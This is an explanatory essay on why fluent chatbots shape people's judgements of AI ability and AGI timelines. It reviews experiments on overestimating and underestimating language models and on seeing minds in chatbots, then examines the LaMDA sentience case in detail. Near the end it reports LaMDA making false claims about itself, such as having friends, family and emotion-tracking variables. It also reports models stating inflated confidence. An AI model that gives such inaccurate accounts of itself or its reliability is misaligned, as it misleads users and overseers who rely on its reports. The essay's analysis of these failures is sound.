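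The figure that should replace the old one depends partly on how AGI is defined. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both fluent, and both fall well short of AGI on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. By that standard, there are now plenty of fluent systems without general intelligence, and fluency is weak evidence of it. The four San Diego researchers count such systems as generally intelligent, so for them these models are no evidence that a system can be fluent without general intelligence. Counting chatbots can't settle the figure either, because their design and training are so similar that we learn little more from a hundred of them than from a few.

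Real users also see more than fluency. If a chatbot finds the mistake in a program that somebody wrote that morning, this is separate evidence of intelligence, and it may be far stronger than the evidence from good grammar. The user might still remember the episode as "it talked like a person". So people who say that conversation convinced them may have been responding partly to something the system did.

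The calculation so far has been about an existing chatbot, but a timeline is about systems that don't exist yet. To make a forecast, we have to replace G with a claim such as "AGI will arrive within ten years". The likelihood ratio is then how much more probable today's fluent chatbots would be if that claim were true than if it were false. It could be above 1 even if no present chatbot has general intelligence, for instance if AGI also requires the methods that produced fluency. Someone who had put the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%, and who thinks the ratio is 2, should raise that chance to about 33%. A person can therefore be quite certain that a chatbot isn't AGI and still reasonably shorten their timeline because of it. How far they should shorten it depends on how language relates to the other abilities AGI requires, and they can learn little about that by chatting with the system.

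### Why the habit carries over to machines

Bergstrom and West suggest in *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks* that people rely on a rule of thumb that anything able to talk must be able to think, which served humans well for tens of thousands of years. They add that companies strengthen the impression by how they present their chatbots, and that people find a chatbot more credible the less they know about the subject. The rule of thumb is a plausible explanation, though difficult to test directly. Few people work through Bayes' rule when they try a chatbot, but the rule of thumb fits the Bayesian account, since for nearly all of that time everything that talked was a person.

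Another explanation, proposed by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, is that people understand unfamiliar agents by starting from what they know about human beings, and about themselves in particular, because that knowledge comes to mind most easily. The resulting judgement may or may not be accurate, but it can help somebody predict what a program will do. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) draws on this work and argues that AI researchers also anthropomorphize when they interpret their own results.

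For language models, the weak point in the inference is the step from one ability to another. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, that one skill often predicts similar skills in a human being, but that the abilities of AI systems are much more uneven. A bar exam, for example, contains only a sample of legal questions. It works because a candidate who can answer them can usually do other legal work, but this assumes that no candidate has memorised a large part of the internet. If one has, a high score may still be a real achievement, but it no longer predicts in the usual way how well the candidate can do the rest of the job.

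### Do people overestimate language models?

The experiments described here tested what people expect of language models, but none included a question about AGI. To test whether fluency makes people expect AGI sooner, an experimenter would have to give them equally able chatbots that differed in fluency and ask for a forecast before and after. Participants in existing studies predicted something easier to score, such as whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. The studies also used models from 2024 or earlier, which made many more mistakes than current ones. Users may have become more or less confident as models improved, so the size of the errors people made in these studies doesn't carry over to systems of 2026.

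Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to other tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 18,972 judgements covered questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, arithmetic and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television sitcom didn't affect whether people expected it to do basic arithmetic. When people did revise, it was more often because of a wrong answer than a right one. One participant explained a revision by saying that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

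People generalised selectively and in predictable ways, which counts against the simplest sceptical story, that one good answer persuades people a machine can do anything. But their generalisations sometimes failed. In one case, people who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it would get a sum right, but it got the sum wrong. In another, the model correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

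To compare models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to imitate people's beliefs, and checked these simulated beliefs against the answers of eight LLMs. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the LLM answered correctly and 0 if it did not, and b is the believed probability that it would. The number α sets how much it matters to be doubtful when the model is wrong. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). For a relaxed user with a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. For a cautious user with a threshold of 99%, it had the worst, 0.379. The researchers concluded that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes are costly.

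GPT-4 did come last at the 99% threshold, but only narrowly, since all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the figures imply that people would have given any of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of getting those right. People therefore had trouble predicting the failures of weak and strong models alike. The ranking also relies on simulated beliefs, and the participants had seen one short answer at a time rather than a conversation.

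A smaller test in the same paper compared generalising about LLMs with generalising about people. Respondents saw answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, without being told which came from people and which from LLMs, and used them to predict performance on other questions. Their predictions were more accurate for people. Since they didn't know who had answered, they can't have generalised differently about machines, so the same way of generalising must have worked better for people. The evidence is modest, covering two subjects and 585 pairs of questions, but it is about the most direct test there is of the idea that a habit learned from people works less well on machines.

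*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how the wording of an answer affects people's confidence in it. Each of the 301 participants read answers to 40 questions, with explanations by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and not shown to participants. They measured how well each separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models' confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the default explanations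 conveyed little of it.

A second experiment compared long explanations, short ones, and ones that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, these were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the clearest evidence that extra fluent text can raise people's estimate of a model without good reason. But participants also responded sensibly to what the text said, and were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Their judgements improved when the researchers matched these phrases to the model's internal confidence, so the default wording was a large part of the problem.

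UC Irvine (2025) said the study showed that people generally overestimate the accuracy of LLM outputs. This is a bit too strong, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and so included far more than usual that the model was unsure about. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right, whereas OpenAI reported 70% on the full exam the questions came from. A participant with a fair idea of the model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident on this set. The choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, or why longer text made them more confident.

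Newer models may still give users misleading signals. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and that the gap widened on harder questions. A user who believed those confidence figures would overestimate the models' accuracy, but the study did not measure whether users believe them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that bad advice from an AI can cut people's accuracy to a third and double their confidence.

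People also overestimate AI for reasons that have little to do with conversation. In January 2023 Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how another person or an "AI system" had done on the same set. Those who received no feedback expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points on average, and the AI to beat them by 3.0. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic. The researchers had matched the AI's results to the human players'. Even after feedback on 15 sets, participants rated the stronger AI about 0.6 points above an equally good person. Nobody had chatted with the AI, so its fluency can't have caused the initial difference. Participants seem to have already believed that computers are good at facts.

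People also expect chatbots to make the choices that people would make. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made economic decisions, such as choices about risk, and predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. Their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. People can overestimate how similar a chatbot is to a person in this way without overestimating how capable it is.

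### How the same habit leads to underestimation

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes "human projection", the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. This assumption can lead people to overestimate an AI when it solves a problem they find hard and underestimate it when it fails at one they find easy.

They tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them and the average person solved 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on problems that people found easy than on those they found hard. Of the 1,133 participants, 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would perform and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for people, though their predictions for it fell about half as steeply as predictions for a person. They made some allowance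 for the difference between machines and people, but not enough.

In a further experiment, participants delegated 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI and saw each result. The best policy was to give the AI only the problems that people found hard. Some participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, while others saw the same performance from a plain "black box". By the end, 34% of those who saw the chatbot gave it every kind of problem, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. The exact difference is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people. But the AI's ability was the same in both groups, so the human-like presentation must have caused the additional overestimation. This experiment comes closer than the others to isolating the ELIZA effect in a judgement about competence.

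The underestimation appeared in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Participants saw some of Dewey's real mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, whereas a recommendation of baby food seems absurd. People who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Dewey answered most questions well, so judging it by its oddest mistakes was misleading, as is judging a language model by its best paragraph.

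Distrust of machines is also older than chatbots. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* reviews two well-known examples. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann reported that people discounted algorithms' advice on tasks that seemed subjective or seemed to need human judgement, often when the algorithm was better at them. They ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

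A label alone can change how much people trust a text. In 2024 Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde reported two experiments in *Nature Medicine* in which 2,280 people read the same answers to medical questions. Some were told that the answers came from a doctor, and others that an AI had been involved. People rated the answers with an AI label as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow them. The fluency of the text could not have caused this difference, because the text was the same. The experiments measured trust in particular advice, however, and someone may distrust a chatbot's medical advice today and still expect AGI in five years.

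The results conflict less than they seem, because the studies covered different tasks. Kelly's participants overrated an AI at trivia, where people expect computers to excel, whereas Castelo's participants discounted algorithms on matters of taste and judgement. The same person could do both with one chatbot, trusting a date it had made up and dismissing its good advice about a difficult letter. Experience corrects such errors only slowly. After 60 rounds of immediate feedback, many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still chose badly, and users of real chatbots often never find out which answers were wrong.

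## What experiments show about seeing minds in chatbots

Mind attribution is a person's judgement that a system has mental states, which can be feelings such as fear or capacities such as planning. People can attribute one kind to a chatbot without the other. The main question relevant to AGI is whether a chatbot that seems to have feelings also seems more capable, and a few recent experiments measured both perceptions.

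### Two theories of anthropomorphism

In 1994 Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and two colleagues proposed that "computers are social actors", meaning that people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. In one of Nass's experiments, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when that computer asked for their opinion than when they answered on another machine, much as they might soften criticism to someone's face. In another, people did more work for a computer that had just helped them. According to the theory, people behave this way because computers produce words, respond to the user and do jobs that people traditionally do.

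The people in these experiments agreed that computers are not human and that nobody should treat them as human, so the theory is about behaviour more than belief. A 2010 experiment on flattery suggests that it takes some attention to resist treating computers socially. People liked a computer that praised them but became suspicious of its claims, and the suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. The effect may also wear off as a technology becomes familiar. When researchers repeated early work with desktop computers about thirty years later, people no longer treated the machines socially.

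In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors to explain why people anthropomorphize some things more than others. The first is the habit, mentioned earlier, of understanding unfamiliar agents through what one knows about people. The second is the wish to explain and predict what an agent will do, and the third is the wish for company. On this account, people should anthropomorphize a machine less once they have a good idea of how it works, and more when it is unpredictable or when they are lonely.

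Experiments support the second factor. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies in which people anthropomorphized nonhuman agents more when the researchers made the agents seem less predictable or gave people a stronger incentive to master them.

The two theories differ about who will treat a chatbot as a person. If Nass was right, nearly everyone will do so to some extent, whatever they know about computers, as long as the chatbot has enough human features. Epley and his colleagues expect people to differ widely, and they expect a user who has learned how a chatbot works to see less of a person in it. But the wish to predict what the chatbot will say could work against the effect of that knowledge. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that treating ChatGPT as a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals is a good way to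 predict its replies. A regular user who finds that this works has a reason to keep doing it, whether or not they conclude that the beliefs are real.

### How many people credit ChatGPT with consciousness

The most widely reported survey is by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. They recruited 300 US adults, roughly matched to the population by age and gender, who read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for subjective experience, such as feelings and sensations, on a scale from 1 to 100. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% attributed some possibility of consciousness to it and 33% attributed none. (The headline is a little off, since the sample was of adults in general.)

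The figures don't support a claim as strong as Colombatto's, quoted in the University of Waterloo's announcement, that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality". On the version of the scale in a later paper, 1 meant that ChatGPT clearly does not have conscious experiences and 100 meant that it clearly does. The 33% appear to be the people who chose 1. If so, the 67% includes anyone who answered 5, who may only have meant that nobody can be entirely sure. Higher ratings are ambiguous too, since a 30 could mean a 30% chance that ChatGPT feels as people do or a firm belief that it has faint or partial feelings.

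People who used ChatGPT more gave it higher ratings. Colombatto told the student newspaper Imprint, in *Tool or conscious entity?*, that the researchers had expected the opposite because they thought frequent users would come to see it as a tool. The result also seems to conflict with the idea that people stop anthropomorphizing a machine as they get to know it. But a survey taken once can't show whether the use or the belief came first. Long use may persuade people that ChatGPT has experiences, or people who already think so may enjoy talking to it more. Loneliness could lead to both. Colombatto also said that "a conversation alone" can make us think that something very different from us has a mind. She may be right, but the study didn't test this, because participants read a description instead of talking to ChatGPT.

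*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the survey fits Nass's theory. The fit is loose, because Nass studied people who were polite to computers while denying that computers had feelings, whereas Colombatto and Fleming asked people what they believed. For example, someone who thanks ChatGPT out of habit but rates its consciousness at 1 fits the theory better than someone who rates it at 60.

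In a follow-up study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked about specific mental states. Ten of them related to intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, and ten to experience, such as fear, hope and guilt. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more willing to take its advice in a decision task, while those who credited it with more experience were, if anything, less willing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in general work on mind perception, between experience and agency, which includes planning and self-control.

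### What makes a chatbot seem human

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested what produces these impressions by instructing Google's Gemini 2.0 to show more or less of certain qualities in its replies. The 115 participants came from the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles area, averaged about 21 years old, and knew they were interacting with an AI.

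For 58 participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth (how friendly it was) and competence (how capable and coherent it was), each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (seeming to grasp what the user is thinking or feeling) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling) at the same three levels. Each participant discussed one topic, such as biology or relationships, and encountered all nine combinations of levels twice, for a total of more than 2,000 interactions across all participants. They rated the chatbot on seven-point scales as they went.

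The table shows how many points the average rating rose when a quality went from its minimal to its maximal level.

| Quality raised | Human-likeness | Rated competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Competence | no significant effect | 2.97 | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | no significant effect | no significant effect |

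Warmth made the chatbot seem considerably more human, but competence had no apparent effect. Participants clearly noticed the differences in competence, rating the most competent version about three points higher on competence than the least competent one. Judging by the precision of the other estimates, the experiment, which had 58 participants, could have missed an effect of competence on human-likeness of up to about half a point, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the effect of warmth.

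Almost all of the increase in human-likeness came between the minimal and medium levels of friendliness. A cold chatbot seemed machine-like, but a moderately friendly one seemed about as human as a very friendly one. According to the paper's discussion, friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, and the most human-like systems were both capable and kind. This claim has little statistical support, because the test for such a combined effect was not significant.

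In the warmth and competence group, participants who talked about relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.09 on average, compared with 3.32 for those who talked about biology or history. The topic made no detectable difference to trust or rated competence.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which people judged how conscious a language model seemed from its dialogue. Their judgements depended less on how much it appeared to know than on whether it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion. The same feature could raise one person's rating and lower another's. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review, gives "I might be wrong" as an example of wording that makes a system seem more conscious. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had less confidence in an answer that began with "I am not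 sure". A hedge of this kind may therefore make a chatbot seem more conscious but less reliable.

### What people hear about chatbots beforehand

Users also arrive with ideas they got from advertisements, news reports and friends. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such messages matter in two experiments, run in November 2024 and August 2025. In the first, 470 US adults without special knowledge of computing watched one of three videos or none. The videos lasted less than five minutes and shared most of their content, but one presented language models as machines and explained their workings, another as tools for particular tasks, and the third as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental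 capacities.

The companion video raised ratings for cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, and for emotional capacities. The cognitive average was 5.00 among people who had seen the video and 4.47 among everyone else, and the emotional average was 2.15 against 1.62. The video didn't affect ratings for bodily states such as tiredness, which stayed close to 1. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had just heard.

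These averages also help interpret Colombatto and Fleming's 67%. Most participants credited language models with a fair amount of thinking and very little feeling, and the emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale even after the companion video. Many people may be unwilling to rule out consciousness, but far fewer seem to firmly believe that chatbots have feelings.

Seeing more of a mind in language models did not make people trust them more. Trust was highest after the tool video (4.77), which did not raise ratings of mental capacity, and lowest after the companion video (4.31).

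In the second experiment, 604 new participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised mental capacity ratings, but it didn't make people rely on Theta more. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with hardly any difference between the groups. Those who had seen the machine video followed contradictory answers somewhat less often than other participants.

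Working with Theta also lowered some people's ratings of language models' cognitive capacities. Among those who had seen the companion video, the average rating was 5.41 for people who gave it after using Theta and 5.83 for people who gave it before. Emotional ratings did not fall. It makes sense that evidence of poor reasoning would lower people's view of a model's reasoning but not of its feelings.

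Beliefs about a chatbot's motives can affect the conversation. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn gave people different descriptions of the same conversational AI before they used it. A favourable description could make the AI seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

### What the separation means for judgements of AGI

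Kadambi's results suggest a fairly weak link between how human a chatbot seems and how intelligent people think it is, although sceptics often assume that the first leads to the second. The greatest increase in warmth added 1.31 points to human-likeness but only 0.40 to rated competence. If this is typical, the ELIZA effect in Turkle's sense, where people respond to a machine as if it were a person, may contribute little to judgements about AGI, and someone who leaves a conversation expecting AGI is more likely to have been impressed by what the chatbot seemed able to do.

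The impression of ability could still be mistaken. In Kadambi's experiment, the same Gemini model wrote all the replies under different instructions, and some of the competence participants saw may have been only a confident, orderly manner. The ELIZA effect in Hofstadter's sense is this kind of mistake, and it can occur even when the program does not seem friendly or alive.

The two impressions also share some causes. Cognitive empathy made chatbots seem more human-like and competent, and raised trust in them. A chatbot that seems to grasp what the user means will seem more like a person and better at its job, and sometimes it will be better. Chen's companion video likewise raised ratings of thinking as well as feeling. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, presenting an AI in a chatbot-like form led more people to overestimate it. Kadambi compared warmer and colder chatbots, while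 Dreyfuss and Raux compared a chatbot with something that didn't converse. Conversation itself may therefore raise people's estimate of a system's ability, even if extra warmth adds little.

None of these experiments varied fluency alone. Kadambi's participants always received replies from a fluent model, although low competence may have made some replies less coherent. Comparing one fluent chatbot with another would not reveal whether fluency makes a chatbot seem both human and competent. The researchers also did not ask participants to forecast AGI. The results are a good reason to doubt that a friendly manner drives forecasts, but they do not show whether fluency does.

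### Why few people see minds in image generators

Programs that produce pictures from a written description are impressive too. Flux's commentary *Thousands of people think chatbots are alive* notes that a picture made with one of them, Midjourney, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The commentary found no one who thought that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had a soul, whereas many people believe something similar about their chatbot. This is one writer's observation, not a controlled study, but it matches common experience. If it is right, great ability is not enough to make people see a mind in a program, which fits Kadambi's result for competence.

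Language is the obvious explanation. An image generator has two of the three features in Nass's theory, since it responds to requests and does a job people used to do, but it doesn't answer in words. A chatbot's words can also carry many social signals. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, collected replies from ChatGPT and sorted them into 17 kinds of human-like behaviour, such as apologising, expressing enthusiasm and referring to itself as "I". They selected some replies for containing words like "I" and "my" and wrote prompts to draw out others, so their list shows the range of these signals but not how often users meet them. A generated picture can express grief or joy, but viewers don't usually attribute the feeling to the program.

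However, people can also see minds in things that don't use language. In an experiment from the 1940s, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and a circle, and most described a story of pursuit, conflict and fear. The shapes seemed to react to one another, which a finished picture does not do. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found people most reliably attribute beliefs and goals to artificial agents that both produce language and respond to what the user does. Chatbots differ from image generators in both respects, and often have a name and a personality as well.

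A controlled comparison would need two programs that produced identical pictures. One would have only a text box for the request, while the other would discuss the picture with the user and call itself "I". If people saw a mind only in the second, the conversation would have to be the cause.

The comparison is less informative about AGI. People who admire Midjourney's pictures may not expect AGI from it simply because it only makes pictures, while a chatbot can discuss both law and cookery. Flux also suggests that people notice mistakes more easily in pictures, such as badly placed fingers, than in fluent text on a subject they don't know. They could therefore overestimate a chatbot's accuracy without seeing a mind in it.

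### Whether the impressions last

An answer on a rating scale may not reflect a settled belief. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, writing for Closer to Truth, separates playful attributions from sincere ones. Someone who says that ChatGPT is in a bad mood today may be joking, as people do about their cars, and a survey that asks how far ChatGPT can feel resentment does not always separate the joke from the belief. There is also no standard measure, so percentages from surveys with different wording are hard to compare. *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* acknowledges that its own measure had not been standardised or independently evaluated.

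The experiments were also short. Chen's participants gave their ratings in the same session as the video, and Kadambi's had 18 brief interactions with a chatbot whose personality kept changing. Richard Dawkins and Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said that LaMDA was sentient, each formed their opinions over much longer conversations with a single system. An effect that is small after a few minutes could grow over months, or disappear as the novelty wears off.

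In Chen's two experiments, the second group, tested nine months after the first, gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities (5.22 compared with 5.58 on the same ten items), although language models had improved. Ratings for emotional capacities hardly changed. The researchers suggest that growing familiarity may explain the fall, whereas Colombatto and Fleming's survey seems to suggest the opposite about frequent users. But Chen's two groups were different people, and the correlation in the survey concerned consciousness, so the results do not directly conflict. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to learn whether familiarity leads them to attribute more or less of a mind to chatbots.

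Age and culture may matter as well. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 1,530 US adults, those aged 18 to 26 anthropomorphized a simulated language model less than older people did. Kadambi's participants were mostly in that age group, so older users might have found the same chatbots more human. The Collective Intelligence Project, which has asked thousands of people in more than 70 countries about AI, reports deep cultural differences in whether people treat it as conscious, so US figures may not hold elsewhere.

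## LaMDA and later cases of people persuaded that a chatbot was sentient

In April 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, sent senior executives a document suggesting that the company's conversational model, LaMDA, might be sentient, meaning able to feel. He had been talking with it for several months. The case is well documented because Google had published a paper on how it trained LaMDA, and Lemoine published the conversations he offered as evidence.

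### How Google trained LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of LLMs built for conversation. The largest had 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Google first trained it to predict the next token in 1.56 trillion words of public text, which included 1.12 billion conversations. An earlier chatbot, Meena, had learned from 40 billion words.

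Google then fine-tuned the model on human judgements. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and other crowdworkers rated each reply for three qualities. A reply was sensible if it made sense in context and did not contradict anything earlier. It was specific if it suited that conversation in particular. If a user says she loves Eurovision, "Me too" is sensible but not specific, while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is both. A reply was interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or was unexpected, witty or insightful. Sensibleness alone would have been a poor target, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it.

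The model learned to predict these ratings as well as to write replies. In a conversation it generates several candidate replies, discards any that it rates as unsafe, and ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the chance that a reply has that quality. Suppose "Me too" gets 95% for sensible, 10% for specific and 5% for interesting, which adds up to 3.0, and the longer reply gets 90%, 90% and 30%, which adds up to 3.9. The user sees the longer reply, although it is slightly less likely to make sense. (The percentages are invented.) The researchers also used the predicted ratings to pick out 800,000 good turns of dialogue from the original training data, and trained the model further on those.

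When a reply fits what people said earlier and adds something a little surprising, they usually take it as a sign that the other person is listening and interested. Google selected LaMDA's replies for these qualities, so LaMDA would seem attentive whether or not it had any inner life. This selection doesn't make the replies empty, since a program can't stay relevant for long without using what the user has typed, whereas ELIZA discarded almost all of it.

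None of the three ratings measures whether a reply is true. Google addressed truth separately by training LaMDA to look things up with a search tool, a calculator and a translator. After this training, known sources supported 73% of its replies containing claims about the outside world. But the raters did not check claims that LaMDA made on behalf of an improvised character, such as "I baked three cakes last week". This exemption was reasonable for a chatbot that was supposed to play characters, but it meant that a remark about LaMDA's own life could be ranked first for being interesting without anyone checking it.

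LaMDA took on such roles easily. When the researchers began a conversation with one line in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest, raters found 91% of its replies consistent with the role. It occasionally referred to the mountain in the third person. The researchers attributed this to training text in which the writers spoke as human beings.

The paper notes that users tend to anthropomorphize systems that behave in human-like ways, even when they know the systems aren't human, and may share personal information when a chatbot appears to do so. It considers it "now quite likely" that talking to a machine will eventually be indistinguishable, in some respects, from talking to a person. It stresses the danger that somebody might deliberately use such a system to deceive or manipulate people. Nobody set out to deceive Lemoine, though, and he knew that LaMDA was an AI system.

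### From a bias test to a dismissal

Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA used discriminatory or hateful language, according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), the Washington Post story that made the case public. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) adds that he looked for bias against particular religions. When he discussed religion with LaMDA, he noticed that its replies turned to its own rights and personhood, and he pursued the subject.

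Lemoine told Tiku that one exchange in particular had drawn him in. He had objected that Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with human orders or safety, seemed to describe slaves. LaMDA's reply was a question about how a butler differs from a slave. Lemoine answered that a butler gets paid, and the next reply was that LaMDA needed no money because it was an AI. He took this as self-awareness about its needs. Lemoine, an ordained Christian mystic, also told Tiku that he had concluded in his capacity as a priest that LaMDA was a person, and had only then tried to prove it by experiment.

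On 28 March 2022 Lemoine held four conversations with LaMDA, and a colleague held five more two days later. In April Lemoine presented them as evidence in a memo to executives, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* The memo says that nobody could yet answer that question definitively, a more cautious position than he later took. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president and one of the LaMDA paper's many co-authors, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claims and dismissed them.

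Lemoine then spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and brought in a lawyer to represent LaMDA. He later insisted that he had only introduced the two, at LaMDA's request (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). On Monday 6 June, Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. Just before he lost access to his account, he emailed a mailing list of 200 people under the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", but nobody replied.

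Tiku's story appeared on 11 June. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, told her that a team including ethicists and technologists had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and much evidence against it. In Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*, he added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that the company knew of nobody else who had made such claims. On 22 July Google dismissed Lemoine, saying he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies and his claims were "wholly unfounded", according to Dawn's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022). In an interview that Fortune (2022) covered at the end of the month, Lemoine warned that LaMDA was biased against some races and religions. Google had asked him to look for something close to this.

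### What the transcript shows

Lemoine and his colleague assembled the published interview from all nine conversations, though it reads like a single long one. They wrote in the memo that they had shortened the material, reordered some exchanges, and reworded some of their own prompts, which they marked as edited. Lemoine (2022), in the public version of *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, wrote that they never edited LaMDA's replies. According to the memo, however, they did join separate replies into one where they had typed "continue" or "go on". The memo linked to the full logs so that colleagues at Google could check the editing.

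An early prompt assumed that LaMDA was sentient, which the interview was supposed to establish. Lemoine wrote that he was "generally assuming" LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA replied, "Absolutely. I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." A plain no would only have meant that LaMDA was sentient but preferred to keep this private. To deny being sentient, LaMDA would have had to reject the premise of the question, just after responding enthusiastically to the offer of a project about itself. Once the first yes was in the conversation, the ranking formula would also tend to favour replies that agreed with it, because raters had marked contradictions as not sensible. The prompt is marked as edited, so the original wording may have been more or less leading.

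Lemoine later asked whether LaMDA got lonely, and it replied that it sometimes went days without talking to anyone and began to feel lonely. His next prompt in the transcript asked for feelings that LaMDA had and humans did not. LaMDA replied that people feel lonely after days of separation, and "I don't have that separation". Its answers contradict each other, but each fits its question, since the first invited a similarity to people and the second asked for a difference. The contradiction may be partly a product of the editing, since the two exchanges could come from separate sessions. Even so, at least one of the answers was not a reliable report of how LaMDA spent its days.

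Several other statements were false, or at least very hard to take literally. LaMDA's replies included claims that it spent time with friends and family, and that anyone who looked at its code would find variables that kept track of its emotions. Lemoine objected that he could look at the code, but the program was a vast neural network and nobody knew where in it a feeling might be. He also asked why LaMDA told stories about things it hadn't done, such as being in a classroom. This doesn't prove that LaMDA felt nothing, and people contradict themselves about their feelings too. But if LaMDA's statements about itself were often wrong when Lemoine could check them, the statements he couldn't check were poor evidence.

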